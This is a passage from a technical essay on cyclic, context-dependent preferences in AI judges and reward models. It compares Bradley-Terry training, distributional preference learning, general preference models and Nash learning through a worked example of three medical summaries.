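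Bower and Balzano assume that a person who could rank all the options at once would use every feature. On this view, the pairwise choices distort one true ranking, and the aim is to recover it. That seems right for most summaries. A patient who receives one summary doesn't benefit from how brief it looked beside another they never see, so salience causes the reversal without justifying it.

Using every feature doesn't always settle the ranking, though. With equal weights, all three summaries in the table total 15 and tie. If brevity counts slightly more than the rest, the order is a, c, b, and if readability does, it is c, b, a. A phone alert and a leaflet need different weights, so correcting for salience still requires knowing the purpose. The method also takes the features and the rule for selecting them as given, which is a strong assumption when the options are free text.

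The best-known data in the paper come from an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues (2017), who showed people images of legislative districts in pairs and asked which was more compact. For three of the districts, the results were:

| Comparison | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| A against B | 100% |
| B against C | 67% |
| A against C | 70% |

Bower and Balzano suggest that when people compare A with either of the others, they notice how indented the outlines are. B and C look alike in that respect, so people comparing them have to consider everything else. The three shares violate strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two majorities. The Bradley-Terry model implies this rule and would require A to beat C every time.

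However, the districts do not form a cycle, because A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the order A, B, C agrees with every majority. The data also don't rule out contexts that are independent of the pair, since the cyclic sum is 1.00 + 0.67 + 0.30 = 1.97. If 67 per cent of judgements followed the order A, B, C, 3 per cent followed A, C, B, and 30 per cent followed C, A, B, the shares would exactly match those Kaufman and colleagues found. The data are therefore good evidence against a single Bradley-Terry score, but they don't show that salience is the reason it fails.

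### Deciding which link to break

To get a ranking from a cycle, one has to give up at least one of its links. In the summaries example, reversing any single link produces the order of one of the contexts:

| Link reversed | Resulting order | Context with this order |
|---|---|---|
| c over a | a, b, c | Phone alert |
| a over b | b, c, a | Specialist's file |
| b over c | c, a, b | Patient leaflet |

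Reversing one link of the cycle leaves an order that satisfies the other two, and the three orders produced this way are the only ones that satisfy two links. When the shares sum to exactly 2, every context must have one of these three orders. With a smaller sum, some contexts may have an order that satisfies only one link, which no single reversal would produce.

Reversing the weakest majority favours the most common context here, the phone alert. That majority is "c over a", which has only 60 per cent support because the preference for phone alerts is a over c. Reversing it gives the order a, b, c, which is the order for phone alerts, so a specialist gets summary a, the worst of the three for a specialist's file. Deleting the link instead gives the same order, because a over b and b over c already imply a over c.

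The number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of options. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents preferences as a graph with an arrow from each preferred option to the one it beats. A repair adds and removes arrows until the graph is a complete ranking, and the best repair makes the fewest changes. The essay proves that finding the best repair is equivalent to removing the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle and then filling in any missing comparisons. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for large graphs.

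There is often no single best repair. The essay counts how many repairs tie for smallest in every possible graph of up to five options. With three options, 28 per cent of graphs have a unique smallest repair, and with five, just under 10 per cent do. The average graph of five options has more than nine. Much of this ambiguity comes from missing comparisons, since the count includes graphs with few arrows or none, but cycles add to it. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav works through a graph of seven options with a single loop of five and finds 49 equally small repairs. In some graphs with four or more options, none of the largest groups of options with consistent preferences keeps its order after the repair.

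One could average instead of choosing a link. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ranks each option by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, and then generates a new, consistent set of comparisons from that ranking. If the service collects the same number of labels on each pair, b wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, a wins 52.5 per cent and c wins 42.5 per cent. The resulting order, b, a, c, matches no context and contradicts two of the three majorities.

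HodgeRank, a method that fits scores to comparisons by least squares, gives the same order if it uses the sizes of the majorities, but gives all three summaries the same score if it uses only the winner of each pair.

The order b, a, c is defensible because it matches the order of the average utilities calculated earlier. For a service that must send everyone the same summary, b may well be the best choice. But those averages depended on how much better each summary is in each context, which the pairwise majorities do not show. A developer who knows where the summary is going needs no repair, because the order for that context has no cycle.

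### The case for treating cycles as errors

All this matters less if cycles are mostly mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Voting with the Graph* that they are, at least when the judge is a language model. They had several models compare every pair among four replies to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The judgements contained a cycle on 5.0 per cent of prompts for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

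Their remedy, Topological Consensus Rewards, searches for an order that agrees with as many of the judgements as possible and deletes the judgements that contradict it. Each reply's reward is then its wins minus its losses among the remaining judgements. The justification assumes that there is one true ranking and that each judgement independently agrees with it with probability $p > 1/2$. Suppose a judge mistakenly puts the worst of ten replies above the best. The judge will correctly place most of the eight other replies above the worst and below the best, and each reply placed this way completes a cycle with the mistake. A correct judgement forms a cycle only if another judgement is mistaken. Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for errors that span most of the ranking, a mistaken judgement takes part in about $p/(1-p)$ times as many cycles as a correct one, or 4 times as many when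 $p$ is 0.8.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by simulating rankings of 8 to 12 replies. On average, 85 per cent of the judgements that the method would remove were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all judgements. However, the simulation assumed a true ranking and random errors, so it cannot show whether real cycles come from errors. The argument also fails for three replies, because all three links belong to the same cycle. They acknowledge that the method is weak in that case, and that it may delete valid preferences when options are better in different respects.

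Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on the repaired judgements. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a model trained with cycles left in scored 51.6 per cent, and one trained with the contradictory judgements deleted scored 52.9. Reversing those judgements instead of deleting them gave 51.0. They take this as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than from firm but mistaken beliefs. But reversal should also do harm if each direction is right in its own context, because it replaces a valid preference with its opposite. The differences are small, given that each score varied by about one point between training runs.

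The cycle rates are better evidence. If a judge has one ranking of four replies and makes independent random errors on 2 to 3 per cent of the pairs, about 6 to 9 per cent of prompts will contain a cycle. So very little noise is enough to explain the rates Liu, Zhang and colleagues found.

The same calculation shows that a low cycle rate is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy. With one set of instructions, the judge Qwen3-32B disagreed with the benchmark's labels on 14.3 per cent of pairs and produced cycles on 6.7 per cent of prompts. If its disagreements had been independent random errors, about a third of prompts would have contained a cycle. Most of the disagreements must therefore have been consistent with one another. For example, a judge that treats every case as a phone alert will produce no cycles, but it will be wrong about every specialist's file.

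The experiments also gave the judge the same written criteria for every pair. That removes one of the main ways context could create a cycle, so it is not surprising if most of the remaining cycles are noise. Context could still create cycles in labels pooled from people who picture different readers.

### What changes the cycle rate in AI judges

Cycle rates are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because larger groups of options have more chances to contain a cycle. A useful baseline is the share of groups that would contain a cycle if a coin toss picked the winner of each pair. That share is 25 per cent for three options, 62.5 per cent for four and 88 per cent for five.

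| Study | Judges | Options | Groups with a cycle | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | Ten models from 2023 and 2024, answering directly | 5 summaries | 4–18% | 88% |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | The same models, reasoning first | 5 summaries | 18–57% | 88% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 replies | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 replies | 8.2% | 62.5% |

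The number of cycles in a dataset is an even less reliable guide. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. There is one cycle if the person prefers 0 to 2, but there are 100 if the exception is preferring 0 to 101. In both cases, reversing that one preference would produce a perfect ranking.

Liu, Guo and colleagues found that models which gave more varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly also produced more cycles, which supports the view that cycles are noise. But they also found that asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing usually increased the number of cycles. For summaries, the share of groups with a cycle rose from 5 to 26 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, and from 12 to 57 per cent for Llama-2-7B. They suggest that a model writing out its reasoning may apply a different standard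 in each comparison. If so, written reasoning, like a salient feature, changes the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from brevity to readability.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more intransitivity when judges reason first, although reasoning made them more accurate. Fewer cycles therefore do not always mean better judgements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found the same when they compared different instructions. The wording that produced the fewest cycles, on 2.3 per cent of prompts, also had the lowest accuracy, 76.8 per cent. It led the judge to declare more ties, and a tie cannot be a link in a cycle.

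More capable judges seem to produce fewer cycles under the same conditions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports less intransitivity for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and a rate of only 2 per cent in one set of GPT-4o's labels. Rewording the instructions has helped less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success, and proposes filtering contradictory comparisons out of the data used to train judges.

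### Several orders within one judge

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues challenged the view that such inconsistencies are only noise. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare pairs from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment published in 2018. The models saw every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

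Chawla and colleagues then measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with what a single ranking plus random noise would produce. They could reject the single-ranking explanation in nearly all cases. When they held the wording and order of presentation fixed, the violations remained significant for every model and task. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

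As an alternative, they fitted a mixture of up to five orders, in which each choice follows one order drawn at random, with some noise. To check that the extra orders did more than fit noise, they predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually did as well as a single order or better. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

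These results make it unlikely that all inconsistency in AI judges is simple noise around one ranking. They are weaker evidence that the extra orders correspond to contexts. City populations have only one correct order, yet four of the seven models seemed to use several. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its orders, nearly level with New York, and 41st in its main one. Neither ranking would be right for any particular purpose. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and suggest different values only for tasks such as the moral dilemmas.

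Rejecting a single ranking does not by itself favour a mixture either, since salient features can cause the same violations. The sum of the three shares could help distinguish the two explanations. A mixture of this kind cannot produce a sum above 2, so a sum clearly above 2 would be evidence against the mixture and for something that varies with the pair.

Chawla and colleagues also applied the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favours sparing doctors and executives over them. The remaining 15 per cent resembles neither. These answers come from many people, so the components may well reflect lasting differences between people rather than anything that changes from one dilemma to the next.

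### Cycles in human choices

Psychologists have looked for cycles within individuals since at least 1969, when Amos Tversky published *Intransitivity of Preferences*. His main experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a little less than the one before but had a slightly better chance of winning. People comparing neighbouring gambles might ignore the small difference in probability and choose the larger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in probability would be too large to ignore, and they might choose the safer one, which would complete a cycle caused by pair-dependent context.

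Eight of 18 volunteers took part. Each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with other choices in between to keep them from remembering their answers. Tversky treated a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were cyclic.

That conclusion does not follow, because someone whose order changes from one moment to the next, like Jim's advisor, can produce a cycle of majorities without ever having a cyclic preference. The usual significance test also does not work for this hypothesis, as Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985. With the correct test, only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 supported Tversky, but it did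 not consider that people might switch between transitive orders.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested that possibility on 107 datasets from earlier studies, many designed to produce cycles. Each dataset pooled choices from different people. The shares violated the limits for a mixture of orders in only 12 datasets, and the violation was statistically significant in four. At a 5 per cent significance level, chance alone could produce about five significant violations. They add that some of the studies let people revise their earlier choices, which may violate the test's assumption that choices are independent. From these results and other data on repeated choices by the same individuals, they conclude that there is no convincing evidence of intransitive preferences.

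This is a strong reply to the claim that people are irrational, but it doesn't show that their preferences were transitive at every moment. Pair-dependent context can also produce shares that sum to less than 2, especially when it affects only some of the judgements. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's experiment and fit a model in which people compare gambles one dimension at a time. The model fits most individuals well, and many of them show the kind of cyclic majorities it predicts. A mixture of orders can fit a cycle in either direction, so a cycle in the predicted direction is some evidence that people were changing their criterion with the pair.

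There is much less evidence on human judgements of text. Liu, Guo and colleagues examined a public dataset in which annotators compared summaries, and found no cycle in 98.4 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five summaries. But a group of five has ten pairs, and annotators had made an average of only 6.3 comparisons for each text, so many groups lacked the labels needed to reveal a cycle.

Still, the original labels contain fewer contradictions than random errors in 10 per cent of them would add. When Liu, Guo and colleagues reversed that share of the labels at random, the share of groups without a cycle fell to 87.6 per cent. In other studies, by contrast, annotators disagree on about 30 per cent of pairs. The labels may be this consistent because a single annotator often judged all the summaries of a text. An annotator who pictures the same reader throughout will not produce a cycle,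 so cycles can appear in the pooled labels only when other annotators, with other readers in mind, judge the same summaries.

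## What is learned when the context is missing from the data

A service can train a reward model on pooled labels even if they form a cycle. Training finds the scores that make the labels most probable, even when no ranking agrees with all the majorities. The reward model then ranks the three summaries in the same order for every request.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies that order. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was, which criterion the instructions named, facts available to the annotator but not to the model, and random lapses of judgement.

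### Ranking by average win rate

They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by their average win rate, also known as the Borda count. With $n$ replies, the average win rate of reply $a$ is

$$B(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The reward model ranks the three summaries by the win rates calculated earlier, which are 55 per cent for b, 52.5 for a and 42.5 for c. It therefore ranks b first, although 65 per cent of the labels comparing a and b favour a. Summary b has the higher win rate because it beats c easily, whereas a loses to c.

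The proof is short. The training loss is at its minimum when a tiny change to any score makes no difference to it. For the score of $a$, this means

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the actual ones. Every reply's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual average. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted win rate against every other reply, so a reply with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

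Individual pairs can still come out badly wrong. If we set the score of c to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for a and 0.34 for b. They predict:

| Preference | Share of labels | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 65% | 48% |
| b over c | 75% | 58% |
| c over a | 60% | 43% |

The model underestimates every link of the cycle by 17 points. When the service had labels only for a and b, the same method put a ahead by 0.62. Adding labels for c reversed the order of a and b, although nobody changed their mind about those two.

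The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each reply any score. The first assumption matters here because a moves into first place if the pair a and b has over a sixth more labels than each of the other pairs. A developer could therefore change the ranking just by choosing which pairs to label.

The second assumption is also unrealistic, because a neural network's scores for different replies are linked. In a dataset like the one Wang and colleagues describe, each prompt has only two replies, so the average win rate is just the majority preference on that pair. Other replies can affect the scores only if the network generalises from one prompt to another, which the theorem does not cover.

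### Strong and weak preferences

The Borda count gives each candidate in an election points for their position on every ballot. With three candidates, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. If each context's ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the context's share of requests, a gets 1.05 points, b 1.10 and c 0.85. These equal the average utilities calculated earlier, because that calculation assumed utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

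Bradley-Terry training in effect always makes this assumption. If a were worth 2.5 in a phone alert, it would have the highest average utility, but every annotator would still give the same labels, so the reward model would still rank b first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state the general rule. A reply's average utility is its utility averaged over the contexts. Its Borda count is also an average over the contexts, but of the reply's percentile among all replies in each context. A reply that is vastly better than the next best therefore gets no more credit than one that is slightly better.

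Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and would rather see something else. Each of them loses 1 point if the chatbot shows the information, while each of the others gains 20. Showing it then has an average value of $0.2\cdot 20-0.8\cdot 1=3.2$ points. But 80 per cent of users answer no, so training on their answers teaches the chatbot to leave the information out, and low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

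Strong preferences need not always prevail, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But a developer who wants to give strong preferences less weight should do so deliberately, and here the lower weight results from the training formula.

Average win rates rank replies in the same order as average utilities if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. This means that each reply's utility varies around its average independently of the others, and that this variation has the same distribution for every reply, with a mild condition on its shape. An annotator's random slips might satisfy this. A phone alert does not, because it makes the short summary more useful while making the complete one less useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons with hidden context cannot, in general, identify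 average utilities.

Another well-known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by lying. Suppose each context corresponds to a group of annotators who want their own favourite to win. If a quarter of the phone-alert group claim to prefer c to b, the share for b over c falls from 75 to 65 per cent. The average win rates become 52.5 per cent for a, 50 for b and 47.5 for c, so a, the group's favourite, wins. If more than half of the group do this, c, their least favourite, wins.

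### When no scores agree with the majorities

No set of scores for the three summaries could agree with all the majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is exactly tied, a reward model can give the higher score to the reply most annotators prefer in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

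The transitivity argument given earlier proves one half. For the other half, if there is no cycle, we can rank the replies in an order that agrees with every majority, number them from lowest to highest, and use the numbers as scores. If there are no ties, every longer cycle includes three replies that form a cycle themselves, so it is enough to check groups of three.

However, training may not find suitable scores even when they exist. Suppose the service stops producing patient leaflets, and 60 per cent of requests are now for phone alerts and 40 per cent for specialists' files. Summary a beats b and c in 60 per cent of comparisons each, and b always beats c. The order a, b, c agrees with every majority, but Bradley-Terry training puts b first because its average win rate is 70 per cent, compared with 60 for a and 20 for c.

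Average utility may agree with the majorities in such a case. If a is worth 3 points in a phone alert and the other utilities stay the same, the averages are 1.8 for a, 1.4 for b and 0.4 for c. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model can get the order wrong even when every majority favours the reply with the higher average utility. So removing cycles from a dataset does not make it safe to ignore the context.

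Liu, Long and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles are. They assume that at least three annotators each rank $n$ replies at random. Either every ranking is equally likely, or the rankings follow the Luce model, in which each reply has a weight within fixed limits and replies with larger weights tend to rank higher. In both cases, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. With only three replies, about 6 per cent of all possible mixtures of the six orders produce a cycle.

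The Luce model does not support their strong conclusion that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. In this model, the probability that an annotator ranks one reply above another is the first reply's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights differ and enough annotators rank the same replies, the majority will prefer the reply with the larger weight in each pair, so there will be no cycle. The cycles in the calculation come from asking a few annotators about a huge number of replies. By contrast, no number of extra labels would remove the cycle among the three summaries.

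Opinions differ on how common cycles are in practice. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a simpler way to train language models on rewards, describes intransitive preferences as frequent. But in the tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a cycle on only 5 to 8 per cent of prompts with four replies.

### Learning a range of scores

Developers who lack the context would at least like to know that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for this purpose. Their model gives each reply a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model predicts

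$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives the probability that a random draw from $a$'s distribution is higher than a random draw from $b$'s. A second version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced utilities and learns a probability for each one.

Both versions train on ordinary comparisons. A reply that sometimes beats excellent replies and sometimes loses to poor ones will get a wide distribution. More labels will not necessarily narrow it, because the width reflects missing context rather than a shortage of data.

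They first tried the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice its number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number. An ordinary reward model instead learned scores close to the Borda count, which is the same for the options numbered 1 and 0.45 because each wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. The distributional model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

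To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they use

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

This is the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between replies. The rest comes from variation within each reply's distribution, which they attribute to hidden context.

They then used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of its comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained models on each half separately and on both together, without giving the models the criterion the annotators had used.

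| Training labels | $r^2$, normal distributions | $r^2$, evenly spaced utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ is lowest for the mixed labels, so the method detected that something was missing. Judging each reply by the low end of its distribution also made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful replies, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

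However, $r^2$ is hard to interpret on its own. A value of 0.53 could indicate mixed criteria under one version of the method and a single criterion under the other. Random errors also lower it, because the definition of hidden context includes them. A developer would need a comparable dataset with a known context to tell whether a given value is low.

The method's main advantage is that nobody has to record the context. If the developer knows which criterion each annotator used, it is simpler to train a separate model for each criterion and combine the models. But annotators may read the same instructions differently without anyone noticing, and then the developer has no record of the criteria they used.

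For the summaries, a perfect distributional model would learn that a has utility 2 in 40 per cent of requests, 1 in 25 per cent and 0 in 35 per cent. It would learn similar distributions for b and c. From these, the service could tell that each summary is sometimes the best and sometimes the worst, but not for which requests.

These distributions do not even predict the labels correctly, because the model draws the utilities of a and b separately, as if a could be for a phone alert while b was for a specialist's file. With the correct distributions, it would predict that a beats b 49 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 65 per cent.

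### Models that can represent cycles

Another approach is to drop the assumption that preferences come from scores. The simplest way is to train a model that takes the prompt and both replies as input and predicts which reply a judge will prefer. Such a model can represent any cycle, but it has to run once for every pair, and its prediction can depend on which reply comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a General Preference Model. It reads each reply once and converts it into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. A fixed formula then compares the embeddings. If each reply has two numbers, $p$ and $q$, the formula is

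$$\log\frac{P(a\succ b)}{P(b\succ a)}=p_a q_b-q_a p_b$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ only changes the sign, so the order of the replies makes no difference. If $q$ is 1 for every reply, the right side becomes $p_a-p_b$, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with $p$ as the score.

Cycles become possible when $q$ can vary. We can draw each reply as an arrow from the origin to the point $(p,q)$. A reply beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three replies whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The embeddings $(1, 0)$ for a, $(0, 0.62)$ for b and $(-1.77, -0.41)$ for c reproduce the pooled shares of 65, 75 and 60 per cent.

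Longer embeddings add up several terms of this kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per reply are enough to represent any pairwise preferences among $k$ replies, and the models they trained use between two and eight. The models also weight each term according to the prompt, so they can apply different criteria to different prompts. This doesn't help with the summaries, because the prompt is the same for all three uses.

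The General Preference Model was tested on four sets of cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted 100 per cent of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. The paper compares the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, but a ranking can get at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right, or 67 per cent.

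The test shows that the new model can learn a cycle, but not that real judges have cyclic preferences. Each set is named after three of the rated qualities, which suggests that each comparison in a cycle follows a different criterion. If so, a model given the criterion for each pair could make the same predictions without any cycles.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. Suppose a fourth summary is better than a, b and c for every use. With two numbers per reply, the model cannot represent both this and the cycle among a, b and c. A reply beats only replies whose arrows lie on one side of its own, and the arrows in a cycle point in all directions, so they cannot all lie on that side. Longer embeddings solve this in some cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for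 any fixed embedding length, there is a cycle for which no reply can beat every member.

Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P(a\succ b)}{P(b\succ a)}=\underbrace{s(a)-s(b)}_{\text{ranking}}+\underbrace{c(a,b)}_{\text{cycle}}$$

Here $c(a,b)$ comes from a General Preference Model. Since this term is bounded, a reply with a high enough score beats all the others.

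If the cyclic part has to average zero for every reply, there is only one way to split a given set of preferences. For the summaries, it is:

| Preference | Log-odds in the labels | From the ranking | From the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| b over c | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| c over a | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.71 |

The ranking is again b, a, c, but the cycle accounts for most of the structure in the preferences. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, measure how far a set of preferences is from the nearest set that scores could produce. The distance is the largest error that remains when the scores are chosen to make it as small as possible. It is zero for a Bradley-Terry model and 0.71 for the summaries.

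Trained models may not separate the two parts this neatly. The split works only if the embeddings average to zero, and in one model that Huang and colleagues trained, the average was (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ranking. Even a perfect split would show only how much the labels conflict, not which labels came from people who had a phone alert in mind.

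The practical benefits so far are modest. On the original RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent for one with 8 billion. On RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues found smaller differences:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Ranking plus cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
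| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These are the best results among the embedding lengths tested. The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick out a correct reply from incorrect ones, so they contain few if any cycles. Any gain probably comes from the models' extra flexibility, and is little evidence of how well they handle conflicting preferences.

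Zhang and colleagues also used the preference models to train language models, and had GPT-4-turbo compare their replies with a fixed set. Training with the General Preference Model gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley-Terry scores in all 12 comparisons. But it produced longer replies, and after a correction for length the win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Huang and colleagues report an advantage that remains after this correction, with 52.2 per cent against 48.8 for a larger language model. They also changed the training algorithm, so the preference model may not account for all of the advantage.

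### Nash learning

If preferences don't come from scores, the language model has no score to maximise and needs another goal. In Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, the goal is to be hard to beat. Two language models answer the same prompt, and training pushes each of them towards replies that judges would prefer to the other's. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objective is

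$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a judge prefers a reply from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium. No other language model can beat it more than half the time.

For the summaries, the solution has to be a mixture, because each summary loses to one of the others. Let $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the probabilities of writing each one. In equilibrium, every summary must win exactly half the time against the mixture:

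$$0.50\,p_a+0.65\,p_b+0.40\,p_c=0.5$$
$$0.35\,p_a+0.50\,p_b+0.75\,p_c=0.5$$
$$0.60\,p_a+0.25\,p_b+0.50\,p_c=0.5$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, and the only solution is 50 per cent for a, 20 for b and 30 for c.

However, the model draws from this mixture without knowing what the summary is for. It sends the best summary for the context in $0.40\cdot 0.5+0.35\cdot 0.2+0.25\cdot 0.3=34.5$ per cent of requests. We can compare this with other policies, using the earlier utilities of 2, 1 and 0:

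| Policy | Best summary for the context | Worst summary for the context | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 35% | 25% | 1.10 |
| Always a | 40% | 35% | 1.05 |
| Nash mixture | 34.5% | 34.5% | 1.00 |
| Context known | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The Nash mixture does slightly worse than always sending b, which is what a Bradley-Terry reward model recommends. Both do far worse than a model that knows the context. However the labels are combined, no policy that ignores the context can send the best summary more than 40 per cent of the time, since that is the share of the most common use.

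Liu, Long and colleagues defend Nash learning on other grounds. They argue that a model trained on a reward tends to give everyone the same reply, while a Nash mixture keeps replies that only a minority prefers. This matters most for questions of opinion. They prove that, without ties, the Nash solution is a mixture exactly when no single reply beats every other by a majority. If three annotators rank $n$ replies at random, the probability that one reply beats all the others shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows.

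But this protects a minority only if the majorities form a cycle. When the service handled only phone alerts and specialists' files, a beat both other summaries with 60 per cent. Nash learning would then always send a, and the specialists, with 40 per cent of requests, would never get b. Even a cycle is not always enough. If a fourth summary beats a, b and c by narrow majorities, the Nash solution is to send only that one.

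Ordinary reward training also does not always lead to the same reply for everyone. Liu, Long and colleagues consider the case where the penalty for moving away from the starting model shrinks to zero. If the penalty weight is instead $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model writes the three summaries equally often, training on the fitted scores would produce a model that writes a 33 per cent of the time, b 65 per cent and c 2 per cent.

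Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it optimises against the most harmful opponent, and users don't choose replies to defeat a language model. They propose starting with one reply and repeatedly replacing it with another, favouring replies that judges prefer to the current one. For the summaries, with equal starting probabilities, the process settles at about 37 per cent for a, 35 per cent for b and 28 per cent for c. It then gives the best summary for the context 34 per cent of the time.

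They also prove that when preferences are close to what scores could produce, Nash learning, ordinary reward training, and their own method give similar results. The choice of method therefore matters mainly when the preferences contain strong cycles. If those cycles come from pooling different contexts, as they do here, finding out the context would help much more than changing the method.

### When nobody can know the context

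Sometimes nobody can find out the context. An anonymous user may ask for a summary without saying what it is for, and the service may have no way to ask. The service then can't use a policy that conditions on the context, so the case for Nash learning is stronger.

If the service always sends b, 65 per cent of users would rather have a. If it always sends a, 60 per cent would rather have c, and if it always sends c, 75 per cent would rather have b. The Nash mixture is the only policy that no alternative beats in this way. Finding it requires no assumption about how much better one summary is than another, whereas calculating b's average utility of 1.10 does.

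A mixture also gives users a chance to supply the context themselves. Suppose they can ask for three summaries and keep the one they like best. With the Nash mixture, 69 per cent of users would see the best summary for their purpose, compared with 35 per cent if the service always sends b. An equal mixture would do slightly better, at 70 per cent, so this supports varied replies, not Nash learning in particular. If the service sent one of each summary, every user would see the best one for their purpose.

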